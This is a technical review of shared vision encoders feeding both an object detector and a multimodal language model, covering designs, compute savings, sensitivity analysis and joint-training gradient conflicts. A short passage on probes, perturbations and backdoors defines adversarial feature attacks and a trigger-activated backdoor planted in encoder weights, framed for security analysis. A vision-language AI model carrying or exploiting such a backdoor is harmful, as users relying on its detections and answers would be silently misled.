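# Sharing a vision encoder between an object detector and a multimodal language model: consequences for interpretability and security

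## What does it mean for a detector and a language model to share a vision encoder?

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into feature vectors, which are lists of numbers that other networks can use in place of the raw pixels. An object detector uses these features to return a box, a label such as "bicycle" and a confidence score for each object it finds. A multimodal language model takes image features and a written question, and answers in text. Engineers often build the two systems separately, each with its own encoder, but the systems can also share one encoder that computes the features once and passes them to both.

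The main reason to share an encoder is efficiency. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) argues that if its encoder needs no adjustment for each task, a single run can serve several tasks, which saves computation on small devices. But the detector and the language model then both depend on the encoder, so a fault or deliberate alteration in it can affect both. Sharing also gives researchers two outputs from which to work out what the encoder's features contain. Few published tests put a detector and a language model on one encoder and measure both, so much of the evidence comes from shared encoders that serve other tasks.

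### From a photograph to boxes and text

Many current encoders are vision transformers, a design that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied to image recognition. A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares, called patches, and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes the words of a sentence. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) traces the steps in LLaVA, an open multimodal language model. The software crops the image to a square, resizes it and divides it into 576 patches, in 24 rows of 24. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, and its layers then mix information among all the patches. The encoder outputs one vector for each patch, called a patch token. Because of the mixing, in a photograph of a cyclist beside a delivery van, the token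 for a patch on the cyclist's wheel can also carry information about the van.

With x for the photograph and f for the encoder, the features are

z = f(x).

Here z is a table with 576 rows, one for each patch token. The detection head g, the part of the detector that reads encoder features, turns this table into detections:

d = g(z).

The result d is a list of entries, each with a box, a label and a score. For the street, it might contain a box labelled "person" with a score of 0.9 and another labelled "truck" with 0.6. Heads produce this list in different ways. Mask R-CNN, a widely used design, first proposes candidate regions and then classifies them. Other heads start from a fixed number of learned vectors called object queries. *Contextual Object Detection with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes one such system, ContextDET. Its queries gather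 information from the image features through six layers, and two small networks then convert each query into a box and a score.

Researchers usually grade a detector by its average precision. *LMM-Det* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2025) counts a box as correct when its label is right and its overlap with the true box exceeds one half, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Average precision ranks the boxes by confidence and summarises what fraction of the reported boxes are correct as the detector finds more of the real objects. The common benchmark COCO averages this score over object classes and several overlap thresholds.

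The language model needs one more part, the projector P, which maps the patch tokens into the space of the model's own word vectors. In the original LLaVA, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, set it out, the projector is a single matrix W, so that P(z) = W·z. (They use the letter g for the encoder, which is f here.) The software joins the projected tokens to the prompt t, for instance "Is the cyclist in front of the van?", and the language model h produces an answer one word or word fragment at a time:

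y = h(P(z), t).

The photograph affects d and y only through z. If two photographs gave exactly the same z, the detector would draw the same boxes for both, and the language model would give the same answer to any given prompt, apart from any randomness in how it chooses words. If the square crop removes a pedestrian at the edge of the street, neither component can recover that pedestrian.

Real systems depart from these formulas in two ways. First, a component need not use the encoder's last layer. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that uses the encoder's final output and also adds features from three levels of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) attach the projector to layer 47 of a 50-layer encoder. When the detection head and the projector use different layers, they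 share only the layers up to the earlier of the two. Second, the detector may depend on the language model. In ContextDET, the box decoder also receives the language model's internal vector for the word it has to locate, so its detections depend on the language model as well as on z, and the two outputs are less separate than in the formulas.

### Where the encoder's weights come from

An encoder is frozen when its weights stay fixed while developers train other parts of the system. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained encoder further, by updating either all its weights or, with LoRA, only small matrices added to them. Liu and colleagues kept LLaVA's encoder frozen throughout training, and *LeVLJEPA* (2026) still lists serving as a language model's frozen front end among the main uses of such encoders.

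Developers have been moving away from shared encoders. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trace a progression from frozen encoders to updated ones, and then to Kimi K3, whose developers trained the encoder from scratch together with the language model. Some recent models have no encoder and pass image patches to the language model through little more than one linear layer, so a detector has nothing to share with them, at least in the sense used here.

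One of the two main ways to pretrain a vision encoder is contrastive learning, which uses images and their captions. CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs, so that an image's vector is similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of other captions. Its training objective compares each pair with all the others in the batch. SigLIP, introduced in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023), instead treats every pair as a separate yes-or-no classification of whether the caption belongs to the image.

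Self-supervised encoders such as DINO and its successors learn from images without captions or labels. In the basic scheme, a "student" network sees a small part of an image and is trained to reproduce the features that a "teacher" network computes from the whole image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) adds this kind of training to contrastive training, so the two families have begun to merge. Readers of the detection literature may confuse the DINO encoder with the unrelated object detector presented in *DINO* (2022).

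### Four degrees of coupling

The detector and the language model are most tightly coupled when both use the output of a single forward pass, meaning one run of the encoder on one image. In ContextDET, a frozen encoder processes the image once. The system then averages the features into a small number of tokens for the language model, and sends the full grid through further layers to the box decoder. Both inputs are computed from the same table of numbers z, so any disturbance of z is present in both.

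In a looser arrangement, each system has its own copy of the same frozen weights. This can happen without any planning. Liu and colleagues built LLaVA on the public CLIP weights and left them unchanged, so any other team that builds a detector on the same unchanged weights ends up with the same f. Siméoni and colleagues trained a detector on a frozen DINOv3, and a language model could use the identical file. Even when the weights are identical, the features may differ, because the two systems often prepare the image differently. LLaVA crops the street image to a square, while a detector may take the whole frame at a higher resolution. The pedestrian at the edge would then be represented in the detector's z but not in LLaVA's. A flaw in the weights themselves, however, would be in both copies.

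In the third case, the two encoders come from the same original encoder but have been fine-tuned separately. Bolya and colleagues produce such a pair from one contrastive encoder. To make the version for language models, they connect it to a Llama language model, train the whole system on text prediction and then detach the encoder. To make the version for detection and other spatial tasks, they train the encoder to reproduce features from its own intermediate layers, with help from a separate model that outlines objects. Encoders in different companies' products can also be related in this way. Qwen3-VL's encoder starts from Google's SigLIP 2 weights, and the Qwen team first trains only the projector, then updates every part of the model. A detector built on the original SigLIP 2 would therefore have an encoder related to Qwen3-VL's but not identical to it.

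The similarity between encoders derived from the same original depends on which layers fine-tuning changed. *Benchmarking and Learning Object-Centric Procedural Understanding in Instructional Videos* (2025) applies LoRA to only the top third of the encoder's layers, which leaves the lower two thirds identical to the original's. Full fine-tuning can change every layer, so how much of the original encoder's behaviour remains has to be measured.

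Finally, a detector and a language model may share features during training only. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMDet*, attach a language model to an existing detector and train the two together on the sum of four losses:

L = L_align + L_box + L_image + L_region.

The first two terms of the training loss are the detector's ordinary objectives, matching regions to words and placing boxes. The other two penalise errors in the captions that the language model writes for the whole image and for single regions. The language model works from the detector's features, so training on caption errors also changes the detector's weights. After training, the developers can discard the language model and run the detector alone with no extra computation.

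SigLIP 2 was similarly trained with a small text decoder that predicts captions and box coordinates from the encoder's features, and Google left that decoder out of the release. *CARE-X* (2026), a model for reading radiology images, reverses the roles, keeping text as its main output and using a box-predicting head as a training aid. That head takes its input from the last layer of the language model, so the two share much more than the encoder. In all these systems, training with the second component affects the weights, but a user who has only the finished model cannot compare two outputs.

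### Arrangements that do not count as sharing

A language model can call a separate detector as a tool. The agent in *SAM 3* (2025) works this way, except that it calls a segmentation model, which outlines objects instead of boxing them. A multimodal language model plans the steps, sends the segmentation model a short phrase such as "delivery van", inspects the returned outlines and decides whether to try again. The two models exchange text and marked-up images, but not feature vectors. Zang and colleagues criticise systems of this type because the language model's representations never reach the detector. The two models may still contain copies or related versions of one encoder, in which case those weights would couple them whether or not one calls the other.

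A language model can also write box coordinates as text. LMM-Det, the system of Li and colleagues, has an encoder, a linear projector and a language model, but no detection head. A user asks for all objects of one category, and the model replies with four coordinates and a confidence score for each box. Average precision requires a confidence for every box, but the probabilities of the coordinate tokens did not separate good boxes from bad ones, so Li and colleagues trained the model to write a score as text. The target score was 1 for human-annotated boxes and, for boxes added by a specialist detector, that detector's own confidence. Qwen3-VL also writes coordinates, on a scale from 0 to 1000.

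In the notation above, such a model has no g, and its boxes are part of y. Checking the boxes against the model's verbal answers therefore compares the language model with itself, and an error that arises inside h can make both wrong even when z is sound. LMM-Det is a less clear-cut example because its frozen encoder comes from OWLv2, which is a detector. Running OWLv2 alongside it would count as using two copies of the same frozen weights, but LMM-Det alone has only one component that reads the features.

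### Probes, perturbations and backdoors

A probe is a small model, often a single linear layer, that researchers train on an encoder's frozen features to test whether they contain particular information, such as whether there is a bicycle in the street. If the probe succeeds, the features contain that information in an easily extracted form, but this does not show that the detection head or the language model uses it. Researchers must choose what to probe for in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder rewrites each feature vector as a few active units that they then try to interpret.

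An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change δ to an image x that makes a model err on x + δ when it handles x correctly. The attacker typically limits how much each pixel can change, so that a person notices little or nothing. An attacker who has only the encoder f can still search for a δ that moves the features f(x + δ) far from f(x). This attack is task-agnostic because it does not require knowing which components will use the features.

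A backdoor is built into the encoder's weights. The attacker replaces f with an altered encoder that produces nearly the same features as f on ordinary photographs, but produces features the attacker chose when the image contains a trigger, such as a sticker with a particular pattern on the side of the van.

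## Which systems share an encoder, and which keep two?

Some research systems send one encoder's features to both a detector and a language model, while others give each component its own encoder. Systems that share an encoder differ in which features each component receives and which parts stay frozen. In several of them, the language model also sends a signal to the detector, so the detector can make errors even when its image features are sound. Nearly all the evidence on these systems comes from design descriptions and benchmark scores. The scores measure how well a complete system works, but they don't show how changing the encoder affects both outputs.

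### Early designs with one encoder

Zang and colleagues designed ContextDET in 2023 to find objects by the words people use for them in context, such as "bride" or "groom", where an ordinary detector has only the label "person". Its frozen encoder can be any of several standard networks. The language model receives only averages of the encoder's features, while the box decoder receives the full grid, so a small, distant pedestrian could be distinct in the grid but lost in the averages.

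The language model runs before the decoder. A small classifier picks out the words in the prompt and the answer that name objects. For each such word, the system adds the language model's internal vector e to the decoder's object queries q:

q̄ = q + Linear(Repeat(e)).

The Repeat operation makes one copy of e for each query, and the linear layer converts the copies to the right length. If the text mentions a cyclist and a van, the decoder searches for both. If neither the prompt nor the answer mentions the pedestrian, the decoder has no query for them and returns no box, even if the encoder's features clearly represent them.

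*CoVLM* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) passes signals in both directions between a language model and a detector several times within a sentence. A CLIP encoder supplies features to the language model, through a linear layer, and to a detection network similar to YOLOX, a fast detector. After writing the name of an object or a relation, the language model can output a special token that starts the detector. The system then copies the language model's last hidden vector, of length D, to every position of the N × N feature grid and joins the copies to the patch tokens, forming an input of size N × N × 2D. The detector returns one box and one confidence score for each position. After removing duplicates, the system averages the patch tokens inside the best boxes and inserts the results into the language model's input. The language model can thus receive features of likely regions after it writes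 "the cyclist is in front of" and before it writes "the van".

Li and colleagues fine-tuned all of CoVLM on more than 97 million image-text pairs, so its encoder is a modified version of the public CLIP encoder. They report a gain of about 14 points in accuracy on Cola, a test of matching captions to images that contain similar objects in different relations. They compared CoVLM with other complete models, so the results don't show whether the shared encoder caused the gain.

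*Groma* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) removes the signal from the language model to the detector. Its encoder, DINOv2 (the predecessor of DINOv3), produces 1,024 patch tokens from a 448 × 448 pixel image. The system merges each block of four neighbouring tokens into one, so the language model receives 256 image tokens. The detection head uses the full-resolution features from the encoder's last four layers and proposes 300 boxes. The system filters these boxes, computes a "region token" for each one that remains, and gives the region tokens to the language model with the image tokens. The language model points to an object in its answer by writing a region's identifier.

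Ma and colleagues trained Groma in three stages and kept the encoder frozen throughout. They first trained the detection head alone on large detection datasets, then the projector and the network that makes region tokens, and finally the language model as well. The detection head runs before the language model and receives no input from it, so Groma proposes the same boxes for a photograph whatever the user asks.

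Groma's detector, however, does not name what it finds, because Ma and colleagues removed the category labels from the detection data and trained the head only to predict whether a box fits something well. The language model supplies all the names. A researcher could therefore check whether the head proposed a box around the van that the language model mentions, but would have no label from the detector to compare with the word "van".

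The fourth early design is *OMG-LLaVA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024). It outlines objects instead of drawing boxes around them, so it gives evidence about segmentation and only indirectly about detection. It combines one language model with OMG-Seg, an existing segmentation model whose encoder and decoder both stay frozen. The encoder takes a 1024 × 1024 pixel image, and the system reduces the resulting features to 256 tokens for the language model.

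Zhang and colleagues found that connecting the frozen segmentation model directly to the language model did not work well. Their remedy was to add the decoder's results to the image features before the language model receives them:

T = S·Q + F.

F is the table of image features, and Q holds one vector for each candidate object. S is a table of weights, computed from the decoder's outlines and confidence scores, that assigns each position in the image to the candidate objects. A position on the side of the van receives the image feature for that spot plus, mostly, the vector for the van. The language model can also output a segmentation token, and a small network converts the token's hidden vector into a query for the decoder, which returns an outline. A mistake in the decoder can affect the language model's answer even if the encoder's features are correct, because S and Q are part of the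 language model's input.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

Among later systems, LLMDet connects the detector and the language model only during training. F-LMM (2025) starts from a finished multimodal language model and keeps all its weights frozen to preserve its conversational ability. It locates objects using the model's attention maps, which show how strongly the computation for each word draws on each part of the image. These maps link words to pixels even in models that never trained on boxes or outlines. The localiser therefore depends on the language model's internal computation as well as on the encoder.

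Other researchers have tried to make encoders more suitable for several uses. *Region based Cluster Discrimination for Visual Representation Learning* (2025) describes an encoder that represents individual regions of an image in a single pass. Its training data include 400 million candidate regions of printed text that text-recognition software found in 50 million images. Both the detector and the language model could benefit from such features, since a detector has to locate objects and a language model may have to read text in the image.

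DINOv3 is the strongest evidence that a detector can reach top accuracy with a frozen encoder. Siméoni and colleagues attached a detector with 100 million trainable parameters to a frozen encoder of about 7 billion. It reached an average precision of 65.6 on COCO. A fully fine-tuned detector built on Perception Encoder, with 2 billion trainable parameters, reached 65.3. On COCO-O, a version of the benchmark with images in unfamiliar styles and conditions, the frozen system scored 66.4 and the fine-tuned one 64.0. The frozen encoder is more than three times as large as Perception Encoder, so these results don't show that a frozen encoder can match a fine-tuned one of the same size.

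The other complete systems that Siméoni and colleagues built on DINOv3 handled segmentation, depth estimation and 3D reconstruction, and none contained a multimodal language model. They did train a text encoder to match a smaller DINOv3, and compared the pair with encoders that learn from captions. DINOv3 ranked the right caption for a COCO image first 63.7% of the time, against 75.9% for Perception Encoder and 71.4% for SigLIP 2. It did better at assigning named categories to regions in the ADE20K dataset, where it scored 24.7 points, against 17.6 for Perception Encoder and 10.8 for SigLIP 2. These results suggest that the best encoder for a detector may not be the best for a language model, although finding captions is not the same task as answering questions.

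### How much computation does sharing save?

In Meta's announcement of DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues cite NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory as an example of the savings from a single forward pass. The laboratory uses DINOv2 for several vision tasks on Mars exploration robots.

A simple calculation shows when such savings are large. Let E be the cost of one encoder run, H the cost of the detection head and L the cost of the language model. Two separate systems cost 2E + H + L for each image, and a shared system costs E + H + L. The fraction saved is

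E / (2E + H + L).

In this example, E is 720 billion operations, close to what Siméoni and colleagues report for their 300-million-parameter encoder on a 512 × 512 pixel image. The other figures are illustrative assumptions of 100 billion operations for the detection head and 1,200 billion for the language model, roughly what a 2-billion-parameter model needs to process 300 tokens. The separate systems then need 2,740 billion operations and the shared system 2,020 billion, or 26% fewer.

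The computation saved by sharing an encoder depends mostly on the size of the language model. A 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14,000 billion operations to process 1,000 tokens, so sharing the encoder saves less than 5% of the total. Sharing helps much more when all the components are small. Three light heads, for detection, segmentation and depth, would need 2,460 billion operations with three encoders and 1,020 billion with one, or 59% less. The case for DINOv3 is therefore stronger for a robot with several light heads than for one detector paired with a large language model.

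Sharing also saves computation only on images that both components process. In a car or a robot, the detector might run on 30 frames a second and the language model on one of them. Using the first set of operation counts, two separate systems would need 26,520 billion operations a second, and sharing would save one encoder run a second, less than 3% of the total.

Differences in resolution further reduce the benefit of sharing. Siméoni and colleagues ran their detector on images resized to 2048 pixels, which contain about sixteen times as many patches as 512 × 512 images. If the language model needs only the smaller image, a separate run for it adds at most about 6% to the encoder's work. Using the detector's run for both would avoid that extra work but produce more than 16,000 patch tokens, far more than most designs give a language model. ContextDET, Groma and OMG-LLaVA avoid this problem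 by averaging or merging tokens before the language model.

If the detector and the language model use identical encoder weights, a device can load one copy and run it twice, at a different resolution for each. This saves memory even though the two don't share a forward pass. One copy of the largest DINOv3 encoder takes about 13 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

### Designs that keep the encoders apart

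*GLaMM* (Rasheed, Maaz and colleagues, 2023) uses a separate encoder suited to each task. A CLIP encoder supplies 256 tokens to the language model, and an encoder from the segmentation model SAM supplies features to a decoder that outlines objects. When the answer mentions an object, the language model outputs a segmentation token, and a small network converts the token's vector into a prompt for the decoder. Zhang and colleagues count two visual encoders in GLaMM and four in Groundhog. They consider this redundant and present OMG-LLaVA as a simpler alternative.

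GLaMM has two encoders, but its two outputs both depend on the language model, whereas Groma's both depend on a shared encoder. GLaMM's decoder combines SAM's features with a vector from the language model, and that vector depends on CLIP's features. If CLIP's features lead the language model to confuse the cyclist with the pedestrian, the decoder may draw an accurate outline of the wrong person. The number of encoders therefore doesn't fully show how errors can spread.

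In *VLM-FO1*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) try to improve object detection in an existing multimodal language model, Qwen2.5-VL, without damaging its other abilities. They keep its original encoder frozen throughout. They think this encoder represents meaning well but lacks spatial precision because it was trained on whole scenes at lower resolution, so they add a second encoder that processes the image in greater detail. A separate detector proposes up to 100 boxes, and the system joins features from both encoders into one region token for each box. The language model then selects the region tokens that match the request.

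The detector receives no signal from the language model, and a user can replace it with a different one, or supply boxes by hand, without retraining anything. Liu and colleagues say that Groma and similar systems, by contrast, need either joint training with the detector or a new architecture trained from scratch. VLM-FO1 reaches an average precision of 44.4 on COCO, against 17.7 for a larger Qwen2.5-VL model that writes coordinates as text. The specialist detector OmDet-Turbo, from which Liu and colleagues derived their proposal detector, scores 53.4 in the same comparison, so the extra encoder and detector close much of the gap between Qwen2.5-VL and the specialist, but not all of it. As in Groma, the object names come from the language model.

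Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a commercial system with two separate visual components. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time, and outputs objects, their properties and feature vectors. A driving vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, uses camera data to interpret rare or complicated scenes. Both feed a third component, the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on a road where the lanes are still clear. The sensor fusion encoder may find enough room to pass, while the vision-language model can contribute a signal to turn around or take another route.

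The two components use different networks and different sensors, since only the first uses lidar and radar. Both use the cameras, so a dirty lens or a misleading sign could affect both. Waymo does not state where the sensor fusion encoder's weights come from, so it is unclear whether that encoder is related to the one in the vision-language model. Waymo also does not publish separate measurements of the two components.

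### SAM 3: one encoder inside, a language model outside

*SAM 3*, published at ICLR in 2026, describes a detector and a video tracker that share one encoder, Perception Encoder, but have separate heads because their tasks conflict. The detector should treat all bicycles alike, while the tracker has to tell one bicycle from another. The developers trained the encoder first, then the detector in two stages. They then froze the encoder and trained the tracker on its features, so the tracker depended on whatever features the detector's training had left in place.

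SAM 3 accepts short phrases such as "delivery van", but it contains no language model that answers questions. It is evidence that one encoder can support two visual tasks, but it does not test pairing a detector with a language model. Developers can connect SAM 3 to an external multimodal language model, which processes images separately. *SAM 3* reports tests with several such models, leaving SAM 3 itself unchanged. On the validation set of ReasonSeg, which describes objects indirectly, the combined system scored 62.2 with a small Qwen2.5-VL model and 77.0 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The language model is easy to replace because it exchanges only text and images with SAM 3.

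Another SAM 3 experiment indicates what a separate model can add. The developers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models on human judgements of whether a set of outlines covered every instance of a phrase. When they replaced SAM 3's own estimate of whether the object was present with one from these models, the main accuracy score rose from 54.0 to 61.2. Human annotators scored 72.8. The second model evidently used information that SAM 3's own estimate did not reflect. But it had also been trained specifically for this judgement, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from having a separate encoder.

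### Designs with no separate encoder

The Falcon Vision Team's *Falcon Perception* (2026) questions whether a perception system needs a separate encoder. Its model is a single 600-million-parameter transformer that processes image patches and prompt words in the same layers. For each object, it outputs a position, then a size, then an outline, using small heads to convert its internal vectors into these results. On SA-Co, the benchmark introduced with SAM 3, it scored 68.0 for outline quality, against 62.3 for SAM 3. The team did not design it for open-ended question answering, so it replaces the detector but not the multimodal language model.

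Falcon Perception has no separate vision encoder, but its outputs are still coupled because they all draw on the same image-patch vectors, much as the components of a shared system draw on z. The patches come first in the sequence and exchange information only with each other, so their vectors do not depend on the prompt. The team initialized the model by training it to imitate the features of DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, so it could share some of those encoders' weaknesses.

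The table sorts the systems by the four degrees of coupling and adds the designs that fall outside them.

| Coupling of detector and language model | System | Encoder during training | Signal from language model to detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | ContextDET | Frozen | A vector for each object word |
| One forward pass | CoVLM | Fine-tuned | A hidden vector, several times per sentence |
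| One forward pass | Groma | Frozen | None |
| One forward pass | OMG-LLaVA (outlines) | Frozen | A vector for each requested outline |
| One forward pass, including the language model | F-LMM | Frozen | Attention maps |
| Same frozen weights, separate runs | A detector and a language model that both use unchanged DINOv3 weights | Frozen | None |
| Related weights | The spatial and language versions of Perception Encoder | Fine-tuned separately | None |
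| Training only | LLMDet | Updated | Only through the training loss |
| Separate encoders | GLaMM (outlines) | One from CLIP, one from SAM | A vector for each requested outline |
| Separate encoders | VLM-FO1 | Original frozen, second one fine-tuned | None |
| Separate encoders | Waymo's foundation model | Not stated | None described; both feed a decoder |
| Separate models | SAM 3 with an outside language model | Frozen for the tracker's training | Short phrases |
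| No separate encoder | Falcon Perception | Not applicable | Not applicable; one network does both jobs |

In a controlled comparison published in November 2026, Brown and colleagues tested whether multimodal language models still need an encoder. Released models differ in their data, size and training, so comparing them cannot show what the encoder contributes. Brown and colleagues instead trained all their models from scratch on the same data. They matched the models by total training computation, including any used to train the encoder beforehand, and tested them on 16 benchmarks of questions about images.

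An encoder trained from scratch with the language model did as well as one pretrained separately. Omitting the encoder made the answers worse, lowering the average score from 44.4 to 39.0 for a language model of 1.7 billion parameters. Adding 0.4 billion parameters to the language model, as many as the encoder had, did not help. But when Brown and colleagues added those parameters to the first eight layers and used them only for image tokens, the score was 45.0. Image processing thus benefits from its own parameters, but they can be part of the language model.

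These results weaken one reason for sharing. If a language model gains nothing from a public, pretrained encoder, its developers are less likely to use one, and fewer detectors will happen to have the same or related weights. A team could still attach a detection head to the jointly trained encoder, or perhaps after the eighth layer of the language model, since Brown and colleagues found that the image tokens change little after that point. They tested neither arrangement, and none of their benchmarks measures bounding-box prediction.

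A detector may also need different things from an encoder than a language model does. In one experiment, Brown and colleagues gave the encoder more pretraining, without counting the extra compute. The encoder's accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs rose from 80.4% to 84.4%, but the language model's answers did not improve. Pretraining that doesn't help the language model might therefore still help a detector, which would be a reason to keep two encoders or accept a compromise. Developers also haven't settled on removing the encoder. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, had none, but its successor, Inkling 2 Small, has a vision encoder with 292 million parameters.

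## How does a change in the encoder reach both components?

A shared encoder's features can change because someone alters the image, edits the features directly or changes the encoder's weights. In each case the features change from z to z + Δz, and both components receive the same Δz. Their outputs may still change by very different amounts because each component uses the features differently.

### Sensitivity to a small change

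A component's Jacobian is a table of its sensitivities. Each entry is the rate at which one output number changes as one feature changes. Let J_g be the Jacobian of the detection head, and J_h that of the projector and language model together, with the prompt held fixed. For a small Δz,

Δd ≈ J_g · Δz and Δy ≈ J_h · Δz.

The variable d means the boxes and their scores before the software discards the low-scoring ones. Text can't change by arbitrarily small amounts, so y means the scores the language model assigns to possible next words.

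Suppose there are only three features and both components are linear. The detector's score for "bicycle" is the sum of the first two features, so its weights are (1, 1, 0). The language side's score for the word "bicycle" is the sum of the last two, so its weights are (0, 1, 1). Because both components are linear, the Jacobian of each is its weights, and the first-order approximation is exact.

| Change in the features | Change in the detector's score | Change in the language side's score |
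|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5, 0) | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| (0.5, 0, 0) | +0.5 | 0 |
| (0.5, −0.5, 0) | 0 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the two changes cancel in the detector, but the language model depends on only one of them. An engineer who tested such an encoder update on the detector alone would see the same scores as before and might approve it, although the language model had become less likely to mention the bicycle. Testing one component therefore doesn't show whether an encoder update affects the other. Measuring how far the features moved doesn't show this either, because the changes in the first two rows are equally large but only one of them affects the language model.

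Real systems leave much more room for changes that don't affect one component's outputs. If an image has 576 patch tokens of 1,024 numbers each, z contains 589,824 numbers. A detector that returns 300 boxes, each with four coordinates and 80 class scores, has 25,200 outputs. So, to first order, the features can move in at least 564,624 independent directions without changing any detector output. An ordinary update is unlikely to lie entirely in those directions, so detector tests will usually show some change, but they don't measure how much the language side has changed.

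An encoder update also produces a different Δz (the new encoder's features minus the old encoder's) for every image, so a test on a few street scenes could miss a large change that occurs only at night or in snow.

The approximation fails near thresholds. If the software drops boxes that score below 0.5, a fall of 0.02 removes a box that scored 0.51 but not one that scored 0.9. Similarly, a small change can alter the language model's answer when two candidate words have almost equal scores.

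The formula also needs an extra term when the language model sends a signal to the detector, as in ContextDET. If e is the vector that the language model sends, then d = g(z, e), and

Δd ≈ (∂g/∂z + ∂g/∂e · ∂e/∂z) · Δz.

Suppose the detector in the example also adds one fifth of the language side's score to its own. The change (0.5, −0.5, 0), which previously did not affect the detector's score, now lowers it by 0.1.

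### Training both components at once

During joint training, developers adjust the encoder using the errors of both components. They usually minimise a weighted sum of the two losses,

L = L_det + λ · L_lang,

where λ sets the weight of the language loss. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which it rises fastest, and each training step moves the encoder's weights against the gradient of the sum. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative, which means that they point more than 90 degrees apart. A step that lowers one loss may then raise the other.

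The three-feature example can show this if training adjusts the features directly. Suppose the detector's score is too high on the current batch of images, and the gradient of its loss is (1, 1, 0). The language side's score is too low, and the gradient of its loss is (0, −2, −2). The dot product of the two gradients is −2, so they conflict, because they have opposite signs on the middle feature. Their sum is (1, −1, −2). A small step of size η against this sum lowers the language loss by 6η but leaves the detector's loss unchanged.

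The remedy in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, called PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

g_det ← g_det − (g_det · g_lang / |g_lang|²) · g_lang.

Removing the part of the detector's gradient that opposes the language gradient leaves (1, 0.5, −0.5). Doing the same to the language gradient leaves (1, −1, −2), and the new sum is (2, −0.5, −2.5). A step against this sum still lowers the language loss by 6η, and now also lowers the detector's loss by 1.5η. If two conflicting gradients are equally long, PCGrad lengthens the step without changing its direction, so it is most useful when one loss dominates.

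*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* reports that its method reduces conflicts and substantially improves learning, but the later *Recon* (2023) finds that such methods reduce the number of conflicts only slightly, and sometimes increase it. In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023), the share of conflicting gradients did not correlate well with the trained models' accuracy. *TRINITY* (2026) describes a video model with three losses whose gradients conflicted early in training and then settled near a cosine of zero, with or without a correction method. A team that finds conflicting gradients therefore still has to measure the accuracy of both components before concluding that sharing does harm.

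Another objection to PCGrad is its memory use. *PiKE* (2025) points out that the method has to store a gradient for every task, which is impractical for a language model with 540 billion parameters. This is less of a problem for a detector and a language model, because only the weights they share need two gradients. For an encoder of 300 million parameters, the second gradient takes about 0.6 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

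Developers can also give each task some parameters of its own. The method in *Recon* finds the shared parameters with the most conflict and gives each task its own copy of them. *Vision-Centric Activation and Coordination for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a conflict inside a language model that had to support both depth estimation and segmentation. Each task had its own query vectors, and performance fell significantly when the two sets could exchange information. The remedy was a mask that let each set draw on the image tokens but not on the other set.

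Another approach is to train jointly first and specialise afterwards. *Mixpert* (2025) reports that a multimodal model trained on many kinds of images improved on each kind after further specialised training, while training on one task from the start gave unsatisfactory results. In *ReDrive*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a driving model's encoder on the sum of two losses, one for the planned route and one for predicting future features. They then froze the encoder and adapted only the planner, so the last stage could not change the encoder's features. None of these experiments paired an object detector with a language model that answers questions, so they show which remedies exist but not how often such a pair would need them.

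### Cases where joint training helped

LLMDet, the detector trained partly on a language model's captioning errors, is the closest published test of what such a training signal does to a detector. Fu and colleagues started from a finished detector, MM Grounding DINO, froze its vision encoder, and trained the later layers, which combine the encoder's features before the detector predicts boxes. LLMDet is therefore evidence about sharing those later layers rather than the vision encoder.

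The first training stage updated only a projector between the detector and a small language model of about half a billion parameters. The second stage trained the detector, projector and language model together on 1.12 million images. The captions for whole images averaged about 115 words, and each image also had up to 16 short phrases describing single regions.

The table gives average precision on LVIS minival, a benchmark with 1,203 object classes, for the version with the smallest backbone. Grounding data are images with boxes matched to phrases.

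| Training | All classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 41.4 | 34.2 |
| Grounding data only | 43.8 | 33.4 |
| Grounding data and region phrases | 43.7 | 34.2 |
| Grounding data and image captions | 44.0 | 33.4 |
| Grounding data and both captioning tasks | 44.7 | 37.3 |

The additional grounding data accounted for 2.4 of the 3.3 points gained overall. The language model's signal added the other 0.9, but it added 3.9 points on rare classes, where grounding data alone had slightly lowered the score. Both captioning tasks were necessary. Fu and colleagues suggest that the language model can't easily connect a word in a long caption to one small part of the image, and that the region phrases supply this connection.

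In other comparisons in the same paper, the standard LLMDet setup scores 44.5 overall and 38.6 on rare classes, so differences of a few tenths overall, or about a point on rare classes, may mean little. The 3.9-point gain on rare classes is much larger.

The gain also depended on good captions. When Fu and colleagues replaced most of their generated captions with ones from a smaller model, the scores fell to 43.6 overall and 33.5 on rare classes, almost the same as with no captioning. Using a larger language model made little difference. Joint training had a less favourable effect on the language model, which tended to write short descriptions even when the prompt asked for detail. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the large number of short region phrases in the training data.

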